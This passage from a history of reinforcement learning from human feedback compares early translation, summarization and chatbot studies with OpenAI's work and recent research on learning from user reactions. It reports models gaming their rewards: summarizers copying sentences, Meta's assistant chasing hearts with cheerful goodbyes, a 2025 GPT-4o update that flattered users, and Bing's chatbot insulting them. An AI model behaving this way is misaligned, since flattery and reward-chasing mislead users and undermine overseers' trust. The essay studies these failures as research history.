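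| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | About 40 contractors: 12,725 demonstrations, rankings for 33,207 prompts | Ranking of four to nine outputs | Demonstrations, reward model, PPO with KL penalty | Labellers' choices; ratings from 1 to 7; public benchmarks |

### What the projects shared

Six of the seven projects fitted a reward model to human judgments. For MIT's chatbot, Jaques and colleagues computed the rewards with fixed formulas instead. eBay's reward model learned very little from the star ratings, but the other five provided the rewards for training a text generator.

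OpenAI also used the same formula for turning scores into predicted choices. The Heidelberg and Darmstadt groups had used the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs, and Ziegler and colleagues extended it to four options:

$$P(y_b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If a reward model scores four continuations at 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, it predicts a 43% chance that the labeller picks the first. Showing all four at once means the labeller reads the prompt only once.

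Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank all the outputs for a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Four outputs make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs give less information than the same number of separate judgments, since each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

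Several projects then used a policy gradient. The Heidelberg group used the plain version and subtracted an average from the reward, one of the two Darmstadt summarizers used a version with a critic, and OpenAI used PPO. MIT and eBay used other methods because neither could collect judgments of new outputs during training.

Nearly all the generators were trained on human text before they received any feedback, but the amount of text varied widely. eBay's starting model was trained on about 35 million words and word pieces of English and Spanish. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion, thousands of times as much.

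### Size of the models and of the label sets

Neither translation paper gives a parameter count, but the published layer sizes imply roughly 50 to 120 million parameters per model. GPT-2 was therefore about ten times as large, and the largest InstructGPT model was more than a thousand times as large.

The reward models differed even more. Kreutzer and colleagues fitted a small recurrent network to the students' judgments, and the Darmstadt group trained a small network on top of a frozen BERT. OpenAI copied the whole language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained all of it on the human choices. The reward model therefore started with as much knowledge of language as the generator whose outputs it scored, at least when the two were the same size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even with the 175-billion-parameter generator,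 partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

The number of labels separates OpenAI's work from the rest less clearly. eBay had 148,000 ratings, more than twice the number of comparisons OpenAI used in 2020. In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000. Summarization needed more labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised the accuracy of the reward model's predictions by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

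OpenAI's 2020 training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time, compared with an estimated 44 hours for the students' ratings. OpenAI also used 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on its 6.7-billion-parameter model.

### Online, offline and in batches

eBay, MIT and the Darmstadt group each worked from judgments or conversations that were already complete. Ziegler and colleagues first tried the opposite. Their system collected labels while the generator trained, paused if the labellers fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. The aim was to keep the reward model accurate on the new kinds of text that the generator was learning to write.

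On the style tasks, labellers had no clear preference between a model trained online and one whose reward model was trained only on labels for the starting model's text. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the online version in 64% of cases according to the results table, though the introduction gives 71%. Ziegler and colleagues still abandoned the online method, because a bug in any one part stopped the whole process, and by the time they had identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in batches, and noted that Facebook researchers had reached a similar conclusion in a study of learning from a teacher's remarks.

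In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues began collecting feedback in batches. They called this the "offline setting", but it isn't offline learning in the Heidelberg sense, because after each batch they trained new models and sent some of those models' summaries to the labellers. According to the paper's list of sources, about 23% of the comparisons included at least one summary from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI could do this safely because paid labellers, rather than customers, read the bad outputs.

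### People or metrics as the judge

All three OpenAI papers used human preference as the main measure of success. The two translation studies used only automatic metrics. The MIT and Darmstadt studies included human evaluation, but on a smaller scale. The Darmstadt tests covered 20 and 30 articles, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 articles for each pair of models and had three people judge each one.

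Human evaluation has its own weaknesses. In 2019, the labellers who judged Ziegler and colleagues' results came from the same company as those who had supplied the training data, which the researchers called "perilous" because a model can learn its labellers' quirks. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Length can also affect judgments. Stiennon and colleagues' models had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for this cut the rate at which labellers preferred them to human-written ones by about five points, though they still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

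In their 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues did not train a model on demonstrations that took as much labeller time as the comparisons, because collecting them would have been too expensive. Their results show that feedback improved on training with Reddit users' own summaries, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them.

### Checks on the labellers

Like eBay's stars, the labels that OpenAI collected in 2019 partly measured the wrong thing.

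Scale AI mixed questions with known answers into the labellers' work and removed people who did badly on them. Yet the models trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, and they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to either. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

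The agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same option out of four 46% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix gives it as the agreement between labellers.) The labellers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the margins of error are wide enough to leave some doubt. Random errors average out over 60,000 choices, but the reward model learns a habit that the labellers share.

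In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues changed the procedure:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements, and wrote instructions.
2. New labellers went through paid training, with explanations of the researchers' own choices, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
3. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story.
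4. The researchers measured agreement throughout, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disputed cases, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

Labellers then agreed with researchers on a choice between two summaries 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also screened applicants on how well they recognized and responded to sensitive content. The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less often than the unscreened second group (77.3%).

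### Ratings against pairs

By 2022 comparisons were standard at OpenAI, but other groups had mixed evidence on whether they worked better than ratings. In the student study, the reward model fitted to ratings beat the one fitted to pairs and led to a better translation system. In the Darmstadt study, Böhm and colleagues found that pairs worked better than ratings for all six neural designs they tried, raising rank correlation by 0.01 to 0.06.

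Those pairs came from ratings, so the result suggests only that a ranking objective suits a reward model even with that kind of data. Böhm and colleagues also called preferences cheaper to collect, citing the Heidelberg student study, although its main finding favoured ratings.

Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Even careful labellers could use the scale differently, so the scores needed rescaling. Many scores clustered at values such as 7 and 8, and a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always choosing one of them. Scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the improving model. This drift is a particular problem when people judge a changing system, which the Heidelberg students never had to do.

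OpenAI still used some ratings. The 2020 labellers marked each comparison on a nine-point confidence scale, although the reward model learned only which summary they preferred. Both later papers also used ratings from 1 to 7 in their evaluations.

In their overview of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues objected to this preference for pairs. They named OpenAI's 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers and wrote that "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated". Taken literally, this is wrong about the last two, which both report agreement rates. The rates can be put on roughly the same scale as the students' alpha by subtracting the agreement expected from random choices and dividing by the most that could remain:

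$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For example, 72% agreement on a choice between two gives (0.72 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.44.

| Labellers | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg students, pairs, all 14 | | 0.24 |
| Heidelberg students, pairs, 5 most consistent | | 0.39 |
| OpenAI 2019, positive stories (best of four) | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries (best of four) | 46% | 0.28 |
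| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, screened labellers | 72.6% | 0.45 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the students could answer "no preference", which probably lowered their agreement. Even so, OpenAI's 2019 labellers were about as unreliable as the students, and its later labellers were at least as consistent as the students who remained after filtering.

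A narrower version of the objection still holds, because OpenAI didn't publish agreement rates for ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same material. Its figures therefore can't show that comparisons are more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues supported their choice by citing a study of dialogue evaluation, which is a different task from summarization. The student study is a more direct test, though a small one.

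Reliable feedback may also matter less than Kreutzer and colleagues assumed. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labellers with poor agreement, the reward model didn't improve. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. The Heidelberg group's experiment with dropping inconsistent raters had also suggested this.

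### What OpenAI's papers say about the other groups

Ziegler and colleagues described the other work in the most detail. They cited the student study as reward learning for translation and the MIT chatbot as learning from implicit preferences, and took the KL penalty from the chatbot work. They noted that the Maryland group had trained on BLEU with simulated human errors, and that Facebook's self-feeding chatbot used corrections instead of reinforcement learning. They called the Darmstadt summarization study concurrent work with a more detailed analysis of the reward, and said their own interest was broader and at a larger computational scale. In explaining why they chose comparisons, they relied on their own early trials and didn't mention the students' result on ratings.

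Stiennon and colleagues gave the Darmstadt study more credit, naming it alongside OpenAI's 2019 paper as the work they followed. They put the rest in a list of fields where researchers had used human feedback as a reward, but some of the citations don't fit. For translation, they cite the eBay paper, where training on the ratings failed, and Bahdanau and colleagues, who trained on BLEU scores and used no human feedback. The same page of the 2020 paper cites Bahdanau and colleagues again, correctly, for training on automatic metrics. The list also includes the self-feeding chatbot, which had no reward.

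In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the entries for Bahdanau and the chatbot. They also counted the Darmstadt study among applications of OpenAI's method to "fine-tuning language models to summarize text". But neither Darmstadt summarizer was a pretrained language model, and the 2019 paper had called the study concurrent.

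## Why the assistant recipe came from another line of work

By 2019, groups outside OpenAI had fitted reward models to people's judgments, trained text generators against them, and kept a chatbot close to its starting model with a KL penalty. None of them combined these steps with a large pretrained language model, as OpenAI did. Six explanations are plausible. The models may have been too small, the raters may have been too unreliable, or cheaper methods may have worked well enough for translation. Companies may have refused to experiment on their customers, researchers may have measured success badly, and their aims and budgets may have been too modest. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations, but companies now train large models on feedback from ordinary users, which belatedly tests some of them.

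### Small models built for one task

A policy gradient mostly shifts probability among outputs that the model already produces fairly often, so when the model is weak, people have few good outputs to reward. Kreutzer reports that learning fails completely if the starting system is too poor. A translation system also can only translate. Perfect feedback would have made eBay's system better only at translating product titles. GPT-3 could already summarize, translate and answer questions, so training it to follow instructions could improve many uses at once.

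Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human feedback in Atari games and simulated robots, planned to apply the method to language models by the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network that the Heidelberg group also used. The results were not promising enough to scale up. Two years later the method worked on GPT-2. OpenAI had also spent that time building software and a larger team, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement, but it suggests that the Heidelberg group's networks would have held back OpenAI's researchers too.

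A stronger starting model didn't guarantee success, though. GPT-2 learned to copy sentences when its labellers rewarded copying. Microsoft's DialogRPT group had a large pretrained chatbot in 2020, but used human feedback only to rank the chatbot's replies.

More recent work shows another advantage of strong language models, which is that they can understand feedback written in ordinary words. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model. They ran the same model twice over a logged reply, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt, and compared the probabilities of each word:

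$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_i$ is the $i$-th word of the reply. If the model gives a word a higher probability when the user's reaction is added to its input, $A_i$ is positive and training raises the word's probability.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05. The signals are +0.15 and −2.3, so training keeps "YES" and removes the extra words. A star rating would have given both words the same score.

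The researchers used 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% and Qwen3-8B from 49.3% to 51.9%. Two versions of a third model, Olmo 3, gained about a point each. The gains were uneven, and Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on a set of hard prompts. Still, a translation system from 2018 could not have processed a written complaint. Facebook's 2016 model for answering questions about films did learn from a teacher's remarks, but only by learning to predict them.

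### Ordinary users as raters

eBay's shoppers rated titles without instructions, while OpenAI trained its labellers and checked their work. That contrast explains the failure of the stars well, but it leaves open whether users' signals are always too weak to train on. Meta has since tried them on a far larger scale.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so collecting the 100,000 hearted replies in their million-reply training set would take roughly 100 million messages. At that rate, the 14,232 exchanges in MIT's 2019 log would have contained about 14 hearts.

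The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with a KL penalty. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from expert annotators' judgments. Three versions of the assistant differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

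| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts, 9.7%, is uncertain because the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts. Its 95% range runs from under 1% to about 19%.

The hearts contained information, unlike eBay's stars. Training the translation system on those stars had worked no better than training it on randomly reassigned ones. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. But the hearts mostly reflected tone and timing. People often give one as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many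 follow-up questions, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them.

More data averages out careless ratings, which may be part of why Meta succeeded where eBay failed. But it can't correct a taste that most users share, because the reward model only learns that taste more accurately.

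OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

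The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI also didn't describe its main reward signal, so it is unclear how much of it came from paid labellers. Long-term satisfaction may be harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether a user comes back are much harder to predict from individual replies.

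Users also reveal their opinion of a reply in what they write next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the last reply, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the unsatisfactory replies according to the feedback, discarded the rewrites that scored no better with a reward model, and trained Llama to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals.

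The table compares this with three other ways of making the training pairs. The first column of results shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, imitating a particular user's judgment, preferred the trained model's reply to ChatGPT's original one. The other two columns show scores on standard tests of how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | User's view | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
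| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New replies, written without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that used the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General reward model picks best and worst replies | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| The same, with a profile of the user | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from new replies written without the user's feedback, which accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained in the first column and nearly all of the gain on the standard tests. The feedback and profiles mainly helped the model suit a particular user. This resembles the eBay result, where copying the log gave most of the gain and the star ratings gave none, although here the users' words helped somewhat.

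In a separate comparison, training on rewrites raised the score for the user's view by 23.4 points with the reward model's filter but only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues list harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts earlier requests among the reasons. The method was meant to replace paid annotation, but it relied on a reward model to make users' comments usable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

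People in these logs complained when something went wrong, but polite users who don't complain are harder to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small language models work on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The judge was sometimes the benchmark's own score, sometimes the model itself, and sometimes a separate model that read the user's reaction.

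An early version of that separate model gave a high score to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own". The next version still scored polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close for two weeks to those trained on true outcomes, but they got worse later because few attempts passed. Across 97 runs on an online shopping task, the share of failed attempts in the training data had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result.

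These models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, many times more than the translation systems of 2018. Each experiment kept the same starting model and tasks but changed the judge, so poor judgments could ruin a run regardless of the model's size.

In another experiment, simulated customers asked an agent to carry out tasks but couldn't see whether it had done so. Kongsilp's third reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading users' reactions more carefully can't fix this. OpenAI's labellers could check a summary against the post, and Lawrence and Riezler had shown their proofreaders a plain description of each database query instead of just its result. Training the raters may therefore matter less than showing them enough to judge the output.

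Some researchers now simulate raters again, as the Maryland group did in 2017. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, trained on logs of real conversations, that write a user's next message, the user's private thoughts and a rating of the assistant's reply. Their ratings agree with human judgments better than those of models only prompted to act as users, and the researchers use the simulators to train assistants. Such a simulator can rate any number of replies, which real users won't do, but it may also learn the users' politeness and preference for cheerful replies.

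### Cheaper substitutes for feedback

Instead of collecting human feedback, developers of translation systems could use millions of sentences that professionals had already translated. A company with no reference translations in its own field could still select similar sentences from public data, as Maryland did to win the Amazon competition, or copy a better system's output, as eBay's researchers did. Kreutzer suggests that these simpler techniques may be "more attractive on the risk-benefit scale for industrial adoption". They also require no change to the usual training procedure.

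No such stock of good answers exists for most of what people ask an assistant. Someone who wants help wording an apology to a sister needs a reply that nobody has written before. OpenAI had to pay people to write demonstrations, and comparisons let the company keep improving a model after it had used up the demonstrations.

Summarization doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation, because both OpenAI and the Darmstadt group got better summaries by training on human judgments even though references were plentiful. The quality of the references probably matters more than their number. Reddit users' summaries of their own posts were easier to improve on than professional translations usually are. This may also be why learned rewards have become common in translation training only recently, now that the starting models are much stronger.

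Christiano has questioned how much reinforcement learning contributed even to assistants, arguing that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. In support, Christiano cites comparisons in which the difference was real but modest between text-davinci-002, which learned from demonstrations, and text-davinci-003, which also went through reinforcement learning. On this view, ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it had a stronger underlying model and a free, simple chat page.

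Critics responded by pointing to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. They argued that average scores on ordinary questions don't show how a model behaves when people try to provoke it. They guessed that Bing's chatbot had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but others blamed poor data. If Christiano is right, demonstrations were a good substitute for reinforcement learning in assistants too, and the contrast with translation is smaller than it looks.

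### Live systems and experimental outputs

The Heidelberg group cited companies' reluctance to experiment on their users as a main reason why learning from feedback was difficult. Kreutzer and colleagues added that companies mostly use feedback logs for one-off quality checks, such as deciding whether to replace a system, and not for training.

OpenAI avoided experimenting on users by paying labellers to read its models' outputs. The Heidelberg group had done much the same with students in 2018, and Riezler went on to recommend the central step of the assistant recipe, as did Kreutzer and colleagues. They advised first learning a reward model from human judgments, which they considered the easier problem, and then using it to score any number of new outputs. Commercial caution therefore explains why eBay's data was hard to learn from, but it didn't stop academics from finding another way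 to learn from human feedback.

Companies have also become more willing to experiment. XiaoIce's engineers were already running A/B tests in the 2010s. In the year before April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Before each release it normally tries the new model on a small number of users and records their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. The translation services of 2018 avoided showing users alternative answers like these.

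The 2015 Heidelberg algorithm updated itself after every score, whereas Meta and OpenAI trained new versions of their models away from the public and then tested them. This caution seems sensible, since a flawed GPT-4o update reached the public even after several rounds of checks.

### How researchers judged success

When a system is trained on ratings and then scored with BLEU, its score rises only if its output becomes more like the references. Training directly on references optimizes for that similarity, so it will usually score higher. BLEU may therefore have hidden improvements that people would have noticed, as ROUGE did when its scores put three summarizers in the opposite order from human readers' rankings.

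Kreutzer admits that she treated human ratings as an auxiliary reward while mainly trying to improve BLEU and similar metrics. When the ratings and metrics disagreed, as at eBay, she found no improvement. She blames both cost and the habits of the translation industry. Advertising companies routinely judge a new system by how often people click, whereas translation companies compare it with the old system on fixed benchmarks to be sure it is better before they release it.

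The MIT chatbots don't fit this explanation, because people rated them directly and they did worse than the model they started from. The Darmstadt summarizers don't fit it well either, because readers preferred them and the method still didn't spread in that form. Poor evaluation measures may have delayed recognition of the translation work, but nothing suggests that they hid a large success.

Judging a model by users' reactions can also mislead, because people can like a change that is bad for them. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

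The ratings were part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up was likely to pass. The Heidelberg experiments had the same weakness because they trained on BLEU and measured success in BLEU. Han and colleagues recommend checking a reward model of users' reactions before any release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. At Meta, the model that earned more hearts scored lower on a separate measure of helpfulness.

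### Aims, time and money

Christiano became interested in the method well before there was a product to improve. In 2015 he already thought the simplest plausible way to make advanced AI do what people want was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to run into trouble once AI systems did things that people can't easily judge. He was interested in remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to evaluate harder work. Both depend on learning from a small number of expensive judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work.

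That aim affected the choice of experiments. Christiano considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that results with real people would be more convincing. The Heidelberg group, by contrast, had used simulated raters since 2015 and published its first results with human ratings in 2018.

In the 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, Riezler distinguished his group's goal from that of work such as Christiano's, in which, he wrote, human knowledge helps a system learn faster. His group wanted to adapt an existing system to its users when their feedback is the only signal available. The distinction is less sharp than he makes it, because Christiano and colleagues' programs also learned from rewards predicted from human choices. But it shows what each group would count as success. Heidelberg needed a better translation system, and reference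 translations were a strong alternative to feedback for building one. OpenAI wanted a general way to learn from human judgment and used summaries and stories as test cases.

OpenAI also had the resources to continue after a setback. After the 2017 prototype disappointed, Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to work on debate next, built a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human preferences. The work required a lot of new software. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left in early 2021. Ryan Lowe led the effort to turn the research into a product, and the result was InstructGPT. At Heidelberg, much of the translation work depended on one doctoral student, who finished her thesis in 2020 and moved to Google. The eBay study was an internship project, and eBay later switched off the rating feature.

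Google, Facebook and Microsoft all worked on the problem and had more money than OpenAI, so money alone can't explain why the recipe came from another line of work. Google left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data in 2016 when its human raters saw no benefit. XiaoIce had hundreds of millions of users, but its engineers left reinforcement learning for the future. These companies had products to improve and other ways to improve them, so a method with small or uncertain gains was easy to drop.

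Christiano believes that other companies would have adopted the method anyway once it mattered commercially, so OpenAI's aims would have affected only the timing. One critic replied that no laboratory unconnected to OpenAI built its own version between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind also published assistants trained this way in 2022, after Irving had moved there from OpenAI. The method's spread through people who had worked on it at OpenAI supports the explanation based on OpenAI's aims, but it doesn't rule out that others would have followed a year or two later.

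### Absorbed or abandoned

The assistant recipe may have absorbed the other lines of work, so asking why they failed may be the wrong question. The KL penalty is the clearest example, because OpenAI's researchers said where they got it. Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* also presents the Darmstadt summarization study as one of two earlier works that OpenAI's later methods draw on heavily. OpenAI influenced other groups too, since Kreutzer and colleagues cited its 2017 work when they fitted their own reward model to pairs.

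Other histories leave these groups out. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's use in language models to a 2018 paper on learned reward models by Leike and colleagues and to OpenAI's 2019 paper. For earlier work, it cites research on control problems and does not mention translation or dialogue. It is a fair history of the full recipe, but it omits how the KL penalty reached that recipe by way of a music generator and a chatbot.

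Reward models for text are better described as a parallel development. Heidelberg had one in 2018, and Darmstadt and OpenAI had them in 2019. The MIT work mainly aimed to learn from logged conversations, which wasn't part of the recipe. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written by an MIT Media Lab alumnus when InstructGPT appeared, lists learning from such data, in the style of "my old labmates", among the directions still worth pursuing.

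Researchers have since pursued learning from deployed systems, and Jin and colleagues cite Facebook's self-feeding chatbot and the 2020 MIT study as earlier attempts. Meta's experiment with hearts combines the two traditions, since the signal comes from ordinary users, as at eBay and MIT, and reaches the model through a reward model and a KL penalty. Meta gave the hearts a weight of at most 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and even that produced the unwanted goodbyes.
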